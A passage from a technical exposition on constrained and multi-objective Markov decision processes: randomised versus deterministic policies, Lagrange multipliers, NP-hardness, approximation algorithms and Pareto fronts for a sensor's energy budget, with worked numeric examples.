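In a constrained Markov decision process, the task is to maximise one return, J₀, while keeping each of the others at or above a fixed minimum, so that J₁ ≥ θ₁, …, J_n ≥ θ_n. This doesn't involve choosing a welfare function or comparing recipients, but it can still require a randomised policy.

The example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* has two states, left and right. On the left the agent can stay or go right, and on the right it can only stay. The two reward functions, r₀ and r₁, both give 0 for staying on the left and 1 for staying on the right. They differ only on the move from left to right, which earns 1 under r₀ and −1 under r₁. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts.

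Suppose that the process starts on the left with probability 0.8, and that the agent stays there with probability p. The expected returns are

J₀ = 0.2 + 0.8(1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p,

J₁ = 0.2 − 0.8(1 − p) = −0.6 + 0.8p.

If J₁ must be at least 0, p must be at least 0.75. Since J₀ falls as p rises, the best choice is p = 0.75, which gives J₀ = 0.4. Always going gives J₀ = 1 but J₁ = −0.6. Always staying is the only deterministic policy that meets the minimum, and its J₀ is 0.2, half that of the randomised policy. Using memory can't improve the result, because nothing after the first step affects J₀ or J₁.

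Starts on the right add 0.2 to the expected r₁ return, and each move from left to right subtracts 1. To keep the expected r₁ return from falling below 0, the agent can move right in at most 20% of all runs, which is a quarter of the runs that start on the left. A deterministic policy moves right either in every run that starts on the left, which is 80% of all runs, or in none.

```
 J1
 0.2 |     A
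 0.0 |-----------B----------------------  required minimum
-0.2 |                 .
-0.4 |                       .
-0.6 |                             C
     +-----+-----+-----+-----+-----+---
     0    0.2   0.4   0.6   0.8   1.0   J0
```

The achievable set is the segment from A (always stay) to C (always go). The constraint allows only the part from A to B = (0.4, 0). B is a vertex of this part but not of the achievable set, so a deterministic policy is not guaranteed to achieve it, and in this problem none does.

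In the terms used earlier, the objective equals J₀ where J₁ ≥ 0 and minus infinity elsewhere. It is concave but not quasi-convex, because its value at B is higher than at either end of the segment.

### Why a Lagrange multiplier does not repair this

The usual way to remove a constraint is to put a price on it. A Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 is such a price, and the agent then maximises J₀ + λ(J₁ − θ₁) with no constraint. This is a weighted sum of returns plus a constant, so it looks like an ordinary MDP. With θ₁ = 0 the combined return is

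J₀ + λJ₁ = 1 − 0.6λ + 0.8(λ − 1)p.

For λ below 1, this is highest at p = 0, where the agent always goes and violates the constraint. For λ above 1, it is highest at p = 1, where the agent is more cautious than the constraint requires. At λ = 1, p drops out and every policy scores 0.4. So no multiplier makes p = 0.75 uniquely optimal.

| Multiplier | Always go (p = 0) | p = 0.75 | Always stay (p = 1) |
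|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The same thing happens in every finite MDP because, as shown earlier, a point that is not a vertex can maximise a weighted sum only if it ties with vertices of the same face. If every deterministic policy is suboptimal in the constrained problem, an algorithm that solves the weighted problem and returns a deterministic policy will give a wrong answer, even with the correct multiplier.

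The multiplier does give the correct value. The highest scores in the rows of the table are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, and the minimum of the highest score over all λ is 0.4, which is the optimum of the constrained problem. The max-min weights of Park and colleagues behaved the same way. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states the general result that every optimal policy of the constrained problem maximises the weighted sum at the best multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too.

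In the table, the column for p = 0.75 is 0.4 for every multiplier. Suppose an opponent sees p and then picks λ to make the combined return as low as possible. Against "always go", the opponent can pick a huge λ, and against "always stay", λ = 0 lowers the return to 0.2. Only p = 0.75 guarantees 0.4. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but only the even mixture is safe if the opponent can adapt.

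The post uses the example to question the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. The hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. A constrained MDP can't in general become an ordinary MDP with the same states and actions, so the hypothesis is too narrow if it covers problems with constraints. (A theorem by Skalse and Abate about scalar rewards comes up in the case of one good and two claimants.)

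### What happens when an algorithm learns the multiplier

Many learning algorithms adjust the multiplier λ as they learn, raising it when a return is below its minimum and lowering it when the return is above it. In the two-state problem, an agent that always maximises the current weighted sum would keep switching between "always go" and "always stay" as λ moves back and forth across 1.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues study this behaviour in a monitoring task with three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the agent moves to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and a third in R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. An optimal policy is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability, which leads the agent to spend a third of its time in each place. The correct multipliers are both 1, and at those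 values the reward is the same in every place, so all policies have the same return.

In their simulation with 1,000 rounds of ten steps, the policy in R₁ jumped between always leaving and always staying, but the share of time in R₁ averaged a third over the rounds. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove more generally that if some policy meets every minimum with room to spare, and under some technical conditions, the long-run average rewards satisfy the constraints with probability 1. The objective also comes close to its optimum if the multiplier changes in small steps. But the theorem applies to the whole sequence of policies, so an engineer who stops training and deploys the last policy may get one that ignores a region completely.

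One remedy is to keep updating the multipliers after training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a policy that takes the multipliers as an extra input, which tells it how far the agent is behind on the time required in each region. They tested it on a square area with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, and all 100 test runs met all four requirements. The policy uses memory instead of randomisation, an approach covered in the case about taking turns.

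Another remedy is to average the policies from all the rounds. This works if the agent draws one complete policy and follows it, but averaging the action probabilities in each place can break the constraints. Suppose the rounds are long, and the agent alternates between R₀ and the two regions in two-thirds of them, settles in R₁ in a sixth, and settles in R₂ in a sixth. It then spends a third of its time in each place overall. But under the averaged action probabilities, the agent stays in a region with probability only 1/6 at each visit and spends 27% of its time in each region. As in the first two-state process, averaging the probabilities this way ignores how much time each policy spends in a state.

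*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests a third remedy, changing the multiplier much faster than the policy. In its simulation with one state and two actions, whichever of the multiplier and the policy changed more slowly converged, while the other kept oscillating. The post says that nearly all papers with a two-speed method change the multiplier slowly, which is the wrong choice if the aim is a good final policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested a method that updates both gradually, with multiplier steps a tenth the size of the policy steps, and the policy was still switching after 400,000 rounds. That result fits the post's diagnosis but doesn't test its remedy. The post's author had not seen a complete analysis of the remedy, and convergence was slow even in the small simulation. Regularisation can also break the tie, as the entropy bonus did for max-min welfare.

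### The best policy depends on where the process starts

In an ordinary MDP, a single deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state, because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen from there. An MDP with constraints may have no such policy.

Let β be the probability of starting on the left. The budget from starts on the right is now 1 − β, and going uses β(1 − p) of it on average. For β above 1/2, the smallest allowed p is (2β − 1)/β, which gives J₀ = 2(1 − β), compared with 1 − β for always staying.

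| Probability of starting on the left | Best p | J₀ with randomising | J₀ of the best allowed deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Whenever β is strictly between 1/2 and 1, randomising doubles the return. In the row for 0.51, always going falls short of the minimum by only 0.02, but a planner restricted to deterministic policies has to switch to always staying, which has the lowest J₀ of all policies. The loss from ruling out randomness can therefore be almost as large as the difference between the best and worst policies.

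An agent that starts on the left should thus behave differently depending on how often other runs start on the right. At β = 0.8 and p = 0.75, its expected return under r₁ when it starts on the left is −0.25. The surplus from runs that start on the right makes up for this.

If the starting state is fixed and known, always staying is optimal from both states. (A note in the post gives this role to the policy that always goes, but that must be a slip, since going from the left breaks the minimum.)

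Offsetting some runs against others may be unacceptable when the constraint is about safety. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people. The expected risk should be low from that moment on, as well as at the time of deployment. They require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history that can occur. In the two-state problem, this stricter requirement leaves only p = 1, so randomising no longer has an advantage.

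The stricter requirement can also make memory necessary. In an example from Gan and Mandal, the process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3, where one action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other gives neither. The limit on future cost is 0 from state 1 and 1 from the other two states. A stationary policy can never take the rewarding action, because it would then also take it after starting in state 1. A policy that remembers the starting state can take it after state 2 and earn γ/2. The earlier proof that stationary randomised policies match all others doesn't apply, because it compares returns only from the start of the process, not after each history.

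### How many states need to randomise

With ordinary constraints, a linear program finds the best randomised policy. In the two-state problem the unknowns are the shares of "stay", "go" and "right", where "right" stands for the only action on the right:

maximise go + right, subject to

stay + go = 0.8,

right = 0.2,

right − go ≥ 0.

The solution is go = 0.2 and stay = 0.6, and the ratio 0.6/0.8 gives p = 0.75.

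The number of constraints also limits how much randomness the solution needs. A linear program like this one has an optimal solution at a vertex of its feasible region, and a vertex has at most as many positive unknowns as the program has constraints, not counting the requirement that no unknown be negative. With |S| states and n minimums, that is |S| + n. Each visited state needs one positive share for its action, so at most n are left over. (States that the policy never visits don't affect this count, because their flow constraints contain only zeros.)

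Some optimal stationary policy therefore uses at most n more actions than a deterministic policy would, and randomises in at most n states. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits this result to a textbook by Eitan Altman. The two-state problem reaches the limit, because it has two states and one minimum, and its solution has three positive shares. Even with a million states, a problem with one minimum has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, between two actions. A minimum that the solution exceeds doesn't count towards the limit, because removing it would not change the optimum.

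The same policy can also be written as a mixture. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2008) show in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that with n constraints, a mixture of at most n + 1 deterministic stationary policies is optimal, and that these policies can be ordered so that each differs from the next in exactly one state. For some policies, this ordering must include a policy with weight zero. In their example, which has two states that the process never leaves, an even mixture of two policies that differ in both states needs a third policy between them.

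Their formula for the weights is simple when the policy randomises in only one state. The weight of the plan that always takes action a there is the share of a under the randomised policy, divided by the share of that state under the plan. In the first two-state process, with a discount factor of 0.5, the policy that stays with probability 2/3 gives a share of 1/2 to "stay" and 1/4 to "go". State 1 has a share of 1 under "always stay" and 1/2 under "always go", so the weights are (1/2)/1 = 1/2 and (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, which match the fair coin from before.

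### Objections to randomising

Even a small amount of randomness may be hard to defend. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation are inevitable if a die decides what each customer sees on a website. Storing the pseudorandom numbers can make a decision reproducible, but it doesn't explain why a customer got a different result from somebody in the same position.

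McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable and make it easier for several agents to coordinate. *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) says that deterministic policies also need little computation and are easy to implement in distributed systems.

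These are arguments from plausibility, and they count against different things. The car example is a good argument against drawing a new action at every step, but a mixture policy avoids this problem by drawing one complete plan before departure and following it, with the same expected returns. Under a mixture policy, the website can still treat two customers in the same position differently. McMahan also mentions a car that runs out of fuel, but that problem comes from constraining an average. Even under a deterministic policy that satisfies a limit on expected fuel use, the car can run out on a bad day because traffic is random.

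Solving the randomised problem and then always taking the most likely action can break the constraint that the randomised policy was designed to meet. At β = 0.8, this turns p = 0.75 into "always stay", which is allowed. At β = 0.6, the best p is 1/3, so the most likely action is to go, and J₁ falls to −0.2, which breaks the constraint. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses a more careful version of this approach. Its algorithm uses random noise during learning and sets the noise to zero at the end. Under the paper's assumptions, with enough samples, the resulting deterministic policy comes close to the best one that meets the constraints.

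### Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard

Excluding randomness also makes the problem harder to solve. The randomised problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The deterministic problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it could be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

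Eugene Feinberg proved this in 2000 by reduction from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the classic hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way roads has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* presents a version of the proof. Each town becomes a state, and each road out of it an action. The agent starts in a chosen town and receives a reward of 1 every time it leaves that town.

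A deterministic stationary policy always takes the same road out of a town. If it returns to the start after m steps, it will do so every m steps for ever, and its return is

1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ + … = 1/(1 − γᵐ).

If the policy never comes back to the start, its return is 1. With four towns and γ = 1/2, a loop through all four gives a return of 16/15, a loop of three gives 8/7, a loop of two gives 4/3, and a road from the start directly back to itself gives 2. So the return is 16/15 only if the policy first comes back after four steps. It can't have visited any other town twice on the way, because it would then have repeated that detour for ever, so it must have visited all four towns.

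The constraints J ≥ 16/15 and −J ≥ −16/15 together require a return of exactly 16/15. A deterministic stationary policy that satisfies both exists if and only if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle. An efficient method for finding such policies would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem efficiently.

Randomised policies can meet the same constraints without a round trip. Suppose the network has a loop of three towns through the start and a route that never returns. A mixture that chooses the loop with probability 7/15 earns 1 + (7/15)(1/7) = 16/15. The test therefore no longer shows whether the network has a Hamiltonian cycle, and the hardness proof fails for randomised policies, as it must if a linear program can solve the randomised problem.

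*Feasible bases for a polytope related to the Hamilton cycle problem* (2019) describes a geometric form of Feinberg's result, in which the Hamiltonian cycles of a network correspond to certain vertices of a polytope built from a discounted MDP. A constraint that cuts through the occupancy polytope creates new vertices along the cut, as it created B on the segment, and solving a linear program can return any of them. A planner who wants a deterministic policy needs one of the original vertices instead, and there may be billions of these with no efficient way to search them all.

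With a single minimum, we can easily find an allowed deterministic policy by ignoring J₀ and maximising J₁, which is an ordinary MDP problem, but finding the best allowed one is still NP-hard. With two or more constraints, finding any allowed deterministic policy is NP-hard. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) proves hardness for processes with either finitely or infinitely many steps.

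Randomising doesn't make every constrained problem easy. The linear program works because all the returns depend on the same occupancy measure, which requires a common discount factor. Feinberg showed that when there are many constraints, each with a different discount factor, even finding a policy that satisfies them all is NP-hard. Under the stricter requirement of Gan and Mandal, finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard even if the policy may randomise. If the policy may also use memory, their algorithm computes one in polynomial time that is close to optimal and exceeds each limit by at most a small chosen amount. The algorithm keeps track of a target for future reward and cost and updates it after each step.

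### What the approximation algorithms achieve

NP-hardness concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so a good approximation may still be easy to find. Whether this holds for deterministic policies with constraints on expected cost was an open question for almost 25 years. McMahan's 2024 paper answers it for one constraint and a fixed number of steps H, with deterministic policies that may depend on history. For any error ε, the paper's algorithm finds a policy that stays within the cost budget and whose expected reward is within ε of the best deterministic policy's.

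The algorithm minimises cost subject to a reward target, instead of maximising reward within a cost budget. The state includes how much of the target the agent still has to earn. At each step, the algorithm chooses an action and a new target for each possible next state, so that the immediate reward plus the average of the new targets is at least the current target. Exact targets would take far too many different values, so the algorithm rounds them to a grid. Rounding affects the reward but not the cost, so the policy stays within the budget.

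The running time grows at most in proportion to H⁷|S|⁵|A|/ε³ times the cube of the largest reward. This bound is polynomial but large, at about 10¹⁷ for 20 states, three actions, ten steps, rewards up to 1 and ε = 0.1. It covers the worst case, and McMahan describes a faster variant, but the result is better evidence that the problem is tractable in principle than that large instances are practical to solve. The result also requires that the largest reward not be too large compared with the size of the problem. A version with a percentage error avoids this condition but requires nonnegative rewards.

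*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) extends the approach to several constraints, including ones of different kinds. The paper's lay summary describes a vehicle that must decide consistently while keeping its fuel use within a limit at all times, its expected CO₂ emissions below a limit, and its risk of wear acceptably low.

The policy is guaranteed to earn at least as much as the best deterministic policy that meets the constraints, but it may exceed each budget by ε. An efficient algorithm can't avoid some violation, because even finding a deterministic policy that meets two constraints is NP-hard.

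Both algorithms compare their result with the best deterministic policy. At β = 0.8, that policy earns only 0.2, and better computation cannot raise this to 0.4. Tolerating a small violation of the constraint sometimes raises the return more. At β = 0.51, accepting a shortfall of 0.02 in J₁ allows "always go" and raises J₀ from 0.49 to 1, slightly more than the randomised policy earns without any violation. At β = 0.8, allowing "always go" would require a shortfall of 0.6.

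## A sensor with an energy budget: randomising in a single state

With one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. An engineer who hasn't chosen a budget would have to solve a new problem for each candidate. Luo and Pappas compute the whole Pareto front at once and show which policy produces each point on it.

The application is a sensor that observes a moving system and reports to a distant receiver by radio. At each step the sensor either transmits or stays silent. A transmission uses energy and gets through with probability p. Between deliveries the receiver extrapolates from the last report, and its error grows. The state is the number of steps since the last delivery, up to a cap. Both objectives are long-run averages to be minimised. J₁ is the estimation error and J₂ is the number of transmissions per step, so the Pareto front is the lower left boundary of the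 achievable set.

A small version shows the trade-off. Let p = 1/2, let the error equal the number of steps since the last delivery, and ignore the cap. Suppose the sensor stays silent for k steps after each delivery and then transmits at every step until a packet gets through. That takes two attempts on average, so the average time between deliveries is k + 2 steps, and

J₂ = 2/(k + 2), J₁ = (k² + 3k + 4)/(2k + 4).

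| Silent steps k | Transmissions per step J₂ | Average error J₁ | Slope of the front from k to k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 10 |

The slope is the rise in error for each unit by which J₂ falls. Suppose the energy budget allows 0.6 transmissions per step. Staying silent for one step exceeds the budget, while staying silent for two leaves part of it unused and gives an average error of 1.75. A sensor that stays silent for one step, transmits at the next with probability 2/3, and transmits at every step after that uses exactly 0.6 transmissions per step. Its average error is 1.5, one seventh lower than with two silent steps.

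### Why the sensor should wait and then transmit

The policies in the table are threshold policies, which transmit if and only if the last delivery was at least k steps ago. To see why they are the right ones to consider, put a price λ on each transmission and minimise J₁ + λJ₂. Let V(x) be the expected future cost, relative to the long-run average, when the last delivery was x steps ago. Staying silent leads to state x + 1. Transmitting costs λ and leads to state 0 with probability p and to x + 1 otherwise. It is therefore worthwhile when

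p[V(x + 1) − V(0)] > λ.

The left side grows with x, because a longer wait means a larger error now and at every step until the next delivery. So if transmitting is worthwhile in one state, it is worthwhile in all later ones.

Luo and Pappas take this result from *Sensor Scheduling in Variance Based Event Triggered Estimation with Packet Drops* (Leong, Dey and Quevedo, 2015). The result applies to a sensor that processes its measurements and sends its own estimate. If the sensor sends raw measurements instead, Leong and colleagues show by counterexample that a threshold may not be optimal when the observed system has several dimensions. If the chance of losing a packet depends on whether the previous one was lost, the sensor may need two thresholds, one for each case.

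Without a cap on the state, the average error of an unstable system can also be infinite. To prevent this, p must be above 1 − 1/σ², where σ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the matrix that moves the system forward by one step. Luo and Pappas test their method on a pendubot, a two-link robot arm with a motor at only one joint, with p = 0.3. Its σ is about 1.15, so p has to be above about 0.25. (Their paper writes the condition with a matrix norm instead of σ. Under the usual norm, the pendubot would fail it.)

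### What the unichain assumption secures

The results of Luo and Pappas rely on the unichain assumption, which means that under any given stationary policy, the long-run behaviour of the process doesn't depend on its starting state. The sensor problem satisfies this assumption because packets can get lost. From any state, a long enough run of silent steps and failed transmissions leads to the cap, so the process keeps returning there under every policy.

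The assumption would fail if the channel were perfect. For example, a policy might transmit only when the last delivery was exactly two steps ago. It would then transmit every third step for ever if it started just after a delivery, but never again if it started three steps after one.

Under the assumption, long-run averages don't depend on the starting state, and stationary policies can achieve every achievable vector. The assumption also implies that if two policies differ in only one state and have different occupancy measures, both must keep returning to that state. If one of them eventually stopped visiting it, that policy would settle into states where the two policies act alike. The other policy could then settle there too, and by the assumption it couldn't settle anywhere else, so the two occupancy measures would be equal.

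### Neighbouring vertices differ in one state

Two vertices of a polytope are adjacent if an edge (a one-dimensional face) joins them. Luo and Pappas prove by counting constraints that adjacent vertices of the occupancy polytope belong to deterministic policies that differ in one state.

With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| unknown shares. The flow constraints and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 together give |S| independent equations. A vertex needs as many independent constraints holding with equality as there are unknowns, so the other |S|(|A| − 1) must come from shares that equal zero. A deterministic policy provides exactly these, because the share of every action it doesn't take is zero.

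Adjacent vertices have all but one of these constraints in common. In a state where two policies choose the same action, they share |A| − 1 zeros. In a state where they choose differently, they share only |A| − 2. So each disagreement removes one shared constraint, and adjacent vertices can have only one disagreement. (Choices in states that a policy stops visiting don't count, since changing them leaves its occupancy measure the same.)

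A sensor with a cap of 20 has 21 states and about 2.1 million deterministic policies, but only 21 of these differ from any given policy in exactly one state.

### How often to choose each action

Let policies 1 and 2 differ only in state i, and let v₁ and v₂ be the long-run shares of time the agent spends in i under each. At each visit to i, the agent takes policy 1's action with probability α and policy 2's otherwise. The task is to find the α for which the resulting policy's occupancy measure is b times that of policy 1 plus (1 − b) times that of policy 2.

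Cut the process into cycles, each running from one visit to i to the next. A state that takes up a fifth of the time recurs every five steps on average, so a cycle that begins with policy 1's action lasts 1/v₁ steps on average, and one that begins with policy 2's lasts 1/v₂. The share of time in cycles of the first kind is therefore

b = (α/v₁) / (α/v₁ + (1 − α)/v₂).

During those cycles the process behaves exactly as it does under policy 1, so this share is also the weight on policy 1's occupancy measure. Solving for α gives

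α = b v₁ / (b v₁ + (1 − b) v₂).

For example, let b = 0.5, v₁ = 0.2 and v₂ = 0.6. Then α = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. Cycles last five steps on average under policy 1 and 5/3 steps under policy 2. On average, one cycle in four follows policy 1 and takes five steps, and the other three follow policy 2 and take five steps in total, so each policy is used half the time. With a fair coin at each visit, policy 1 would be used three-quarters of the time because its cycles are longer, so the formula gives it a lower probability.

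The same formula gives the probability of 2/3 in the small sensor problem. The policies with one and two silent steps differ only in state 1. Each policy visits that state once between deliveries, so v₁ = 1/3 and v₂ = 1/4. To average 0.6 transmissions per step, the sensor needs weight b = 0.6 on the first policy, which gives α = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2/3.

The formula also holds with discounting if v₁ and v₂ are discounted shares of time. For an even mixture in the first two-state process, it gives the 2/3 found earlier. Denardo and colleagues give a formula for the reverse conversion, which finds the weights of the plans, and they credit an earlier formula to Altman. Luo and Pappas derive the version for average costs.

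The formula works only if both visit rates are positive, and the unichain assumption matters for this reason. Under the average criterion, the same two-state process has v₁ = 1 for staying and v₂ = 0 for going. The formula then gives α = 1 for every positive b, so the policy always stays, whatever mixture the planner wanted.

### Tracing the front of the sensor problem

In the sensor problem, every vertex of the front is a threshold policy, so the only neighbours to check are the policies with the next lower and next higher thresholds. Without solving any MDPs, an engineer can start with "always transmit", raise the threshold one step at a time, calculate J₁ and J₂ from the average cycle between deliveries, and join the resulting points with straight lines.

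Trying many values of λ instead would repeat a lot of work. In the small version, every λ between 2.5 and 4.5 leads to the same policy, two silent steps. For the pendubot, Luo and Pappas find one vertex that is optimal for every λ between 108.7 and 178.1. Other policies also become optimal only at the ends of such an interval, where all points on an edge are equally good.

Luo, Li and Pappas (2025), in *Value of Communication in Goal-Oriented Semantic Communications*, call the slope of the front the value of communication. In the table, it falls from 10 to 1 as the sensor transmits more often, so an extra transmission helps most when the sensor rarely transmits. Their analysis covers two objectives but allows infinitely many states and unbounded errors. A sensor can store the corner policies in a lookup table, and when its budget changes, it only has to pick the two neighbouring entries and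 recompute the mixing weight. Their algorithm, SPLIT, finds the whole front by solving a number of MDPs proportional to the number of corners. In their tests, approximate methods needed more than ten times as many solutions to come close to the front.

### Adding a nonlinear cost

Luo and Pappas also consider a cost that rises nonlinearly with use, since frequent transmission can wear out hardware disproportionately. They minimise J₁ + ρ(J₂), where

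ρ(J₂) = 200/(1 + exp(−17(J₂ − 0.6))).

This penalty is about 6 at a rate of 0.4 transmissions per step, 100 at 0.6 and 194 at 0.8. Ordinary dynamic programming can't handle this penalty because it depends on the long-run average rate and doesn't split into a sum of costs for each step. But the total cost is strictly increasing in both J₁ and J₂, so its minimum lies on the front. Once the front is known, we can find the minimum by searching along a single line.

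Along an edge, J₁ falls linearly as J₂ rises. The total can have a minimum inside the edge only where the penalty rises as fast as J₁ falls and is getting steeper. This penalty gets steeper only up to a rate of 0.6, so above that rate the best point must be a vertex. For the pendubot, the best point lies inside an edge, so the sensor should mix two neighbouring thresholds.

The gain from mixing depends on the objective. In the small version, minimising J₁ + 2J₂² gives a total of 2.222 for the best threshold and 2.219 for the best mixture, a difference of under 0.2%. The gain was much larger under the hard budget of 0.6 because that budget ruled out the neighbouring threshold, while a smooth penalty only adds slightly to its total.

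### Three objectives can require two random states

With two objectives, the front consists only of vertices and edges, so randomising in one state is enough to reach every point on it. With three, the front can also include flat polygons, and a nonlinear objective may have its optimum inside one of them.

Suppose a process alternates between two states. In the first, the agent gives a reward of 6 to recipient 1 or recipient 2. In the second, it gives 6 to recipient 2 or recipient 3. If x is the probability of choosing recipient 1 and y is the probability of choosing recipient 3, the average returns are

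(3x, 6 − 3x − 3y, 3y).

Both the minimum and the product of the returns are highest at (2, 2, 2). A first return of 2 requires x = 2/3 and a third return of 2 requires y = 2/3, so a stationary policy must randomise in both states to reach this point. A stationary policy that randomises in only one state can achieve a minimum of at most 1.5, and a deterministic one always leaves one recipient with nothing. Luo and Pappas suggest the vertices and edges as a representative set of solutions because their policies are easy to compute and use, but in this example that set does not include the fairest policy.

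Randomising in K − 1 states, where K is the number of objectives, is always enough to reach a point on the Pareto front, although they say that such an optimum may require up to K. We can find a suitable policy by optimising one return while requiring the other K − 1 to be at least as good as at that point. Any solution must have the same return vector, since otherwise it would improve on a Pareto-optimal point. This problem has K − 1 constraints, so by the earlier count it has a solution that randomises in at most K − 1 states. The example reaches this limit, with three objectives and randomisation in two states.

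### Searching from neighbour to neighbour

Most problems have no threshold property to pick out the right neighbours. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, give a general method for discounted problems in which every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Their algorithm finds a first vertex of the front by solving one ordinary MDP with arbitrary positive weights on the rewards. It then evaluates every deterministic policy that differs from this one in a single state and discards those that are worse than another in some return and better in none. From the remaining return vectors it builds the part of the convex hull around the current vertex and keeps the faces that belong to the Pareto front. It adds the corners of those faces to a queue and repeats the process until the queue is empty.

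Selecting faces is necessary because two neighbouring vertices can both be on the front even if the edge between them is not. Luo and Pappas state the opposite as part of a theorem, but the earlier choice among A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (6, 6) is a counterexample. All three options are Pareto-optimal, and any two of them differ in the only state, but the midpoint between A and B is (5, 5), which is worse than C for both recipients.

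Li and colleagues use the weights for which a face is optimal to test whether it is on the front. A face of the highest dimension is on the front if those weights are all positive. A smaller face, such as an edge of a solid, is on the front if some combination of the weights of the large faces that meet there has only positive entries. Two faces with weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both fail the test, but the edge between them passes because the weights add up to (1, 2, 1). In a process with only four states, three actions and three rewards, Li and colleagues find a vertex that lies on an edge of the front but on none of its polygons, so a list of vertices alone wouldn't show which edges and polygons make up the front. *Optimistic linear support* (OLS), an established method that repeatedly chooses new weights and solves the resulting MDP, produces only such a list. *Multi-objective Markov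 Decision Process* (2026), which extends dynamic programming to sets of vectors, uses randomised policies throughout because deterministic ones may miss part of the front.

The search relies on neighbouring policies on the front differing in only one state, which Li and colleagues prove for almost all transition probabilities and rewards. Policies on the same edge of the front are all optimal for the same weights, so mixing their actions in any proportion gives another optimal policy whose return vector stays on the edge. As the proportion changes, the return vector traces a straight line if the policies at the two ends differ in one state, but almost always a curve if they differ in more, and a curve can't lie on a straight edge.

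Exceptions occur only through an exact coincidence. Suppose a process alternates between two states, and the agent chooses between rewards of (2, 0) and (0, 2) in each. The achievable set is a segment whose endpoints come from policies that differ in both states. If (2, 0) becomes (3, 0) in one of the states, the front gains a corner between the endpoints, and each of its two edges now joins policies that differ in one state. Luo and Pappas need no such exception because their theorem is about the occupancy polytope, where the coincidence can't occur, but the exception does apply when the theorem is carried over to the achievable set.

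Li and colleagues compared their algorithm with a method that lists all deterministic policies and builds the convex hull of the non-dominated ones. On problems with three rewards, five or eight states and five to seven actions, their algorithm found every face of the front. They describe the listing method's running time as exponential in the number of actions. But the number of deterministic policies is |A| to the power |S|, which is exponential in the number of states and grows more slowly with the number of actions. With eight states, there are 390,625 policies for five actions and about 5.8 million for seven.

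They also compared it with OLS on problems with four rewards. OLS solves a new MDP for each vertex it finds and compares its weights with all the earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of vertices. The neighbour search solves only one MDP, but at each vertex it evaluates up to |S|(|A| − 1) policies, or 48 for eight states and seven actions. Evaluating one policy takes less computation than solving an MDP, but 48 evaluations may not. The measured running times favoured the neighbour search as the problems grew, though the largest had only eight states. Both methods also take longer when the front has more vertices, and the analysis gives no useful upper bound on that number.

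## Taking turns: when memory can replace chance

When the same choice comes up repeatedly, an agent can give each recipient a turn instead of tossing a coin. The simplest case is a process that never ends, with one state and two actions that give rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The objective is the smaller of the two expected returns.

The two returns sum to 1/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. The achievable set is therefore the segment from (1/(1 − γ), 0) to (0, 1/(1 − γ)), and its midpoint is the best point. The agent can reach the midpoint by tossing a fair coin, either once at the start or at every step. A deterministic policy here is a fixed sequence of turns, because there are no random events to react to.

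With γ = 0.4, the discounted rewards total 5/3, so an even lottery gives each recipient 5/6 in expectation. No sequence of turns does as well, because whoever gets the first reward has at least 1, which leaves at most 2/3 for the other. The best minimum from taking turns is therefore 2/3.

With γ = 0.5, the first reward is worth 1 and all the later ones together are also worth 1. Giving the first reward to the first recipient and all the later ones to the second yields returns of exactly (1, 1), the same as the lottery's expected returns.

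### Why the threshold is 0.5

At γ = 0.5, the turns in order give the first recipient's return in binary, with a 1 for each of that recipient's turns, a 0 for each of the other's, and a point after the first digit. Every number from 0 to 2 has such an expansion, so each point on the segment has a sequence of turns that reaches it. For example, 2/3 is 0.101010… in binary, so alternating, with the second recipient going first, gives (2/3, 4/3).

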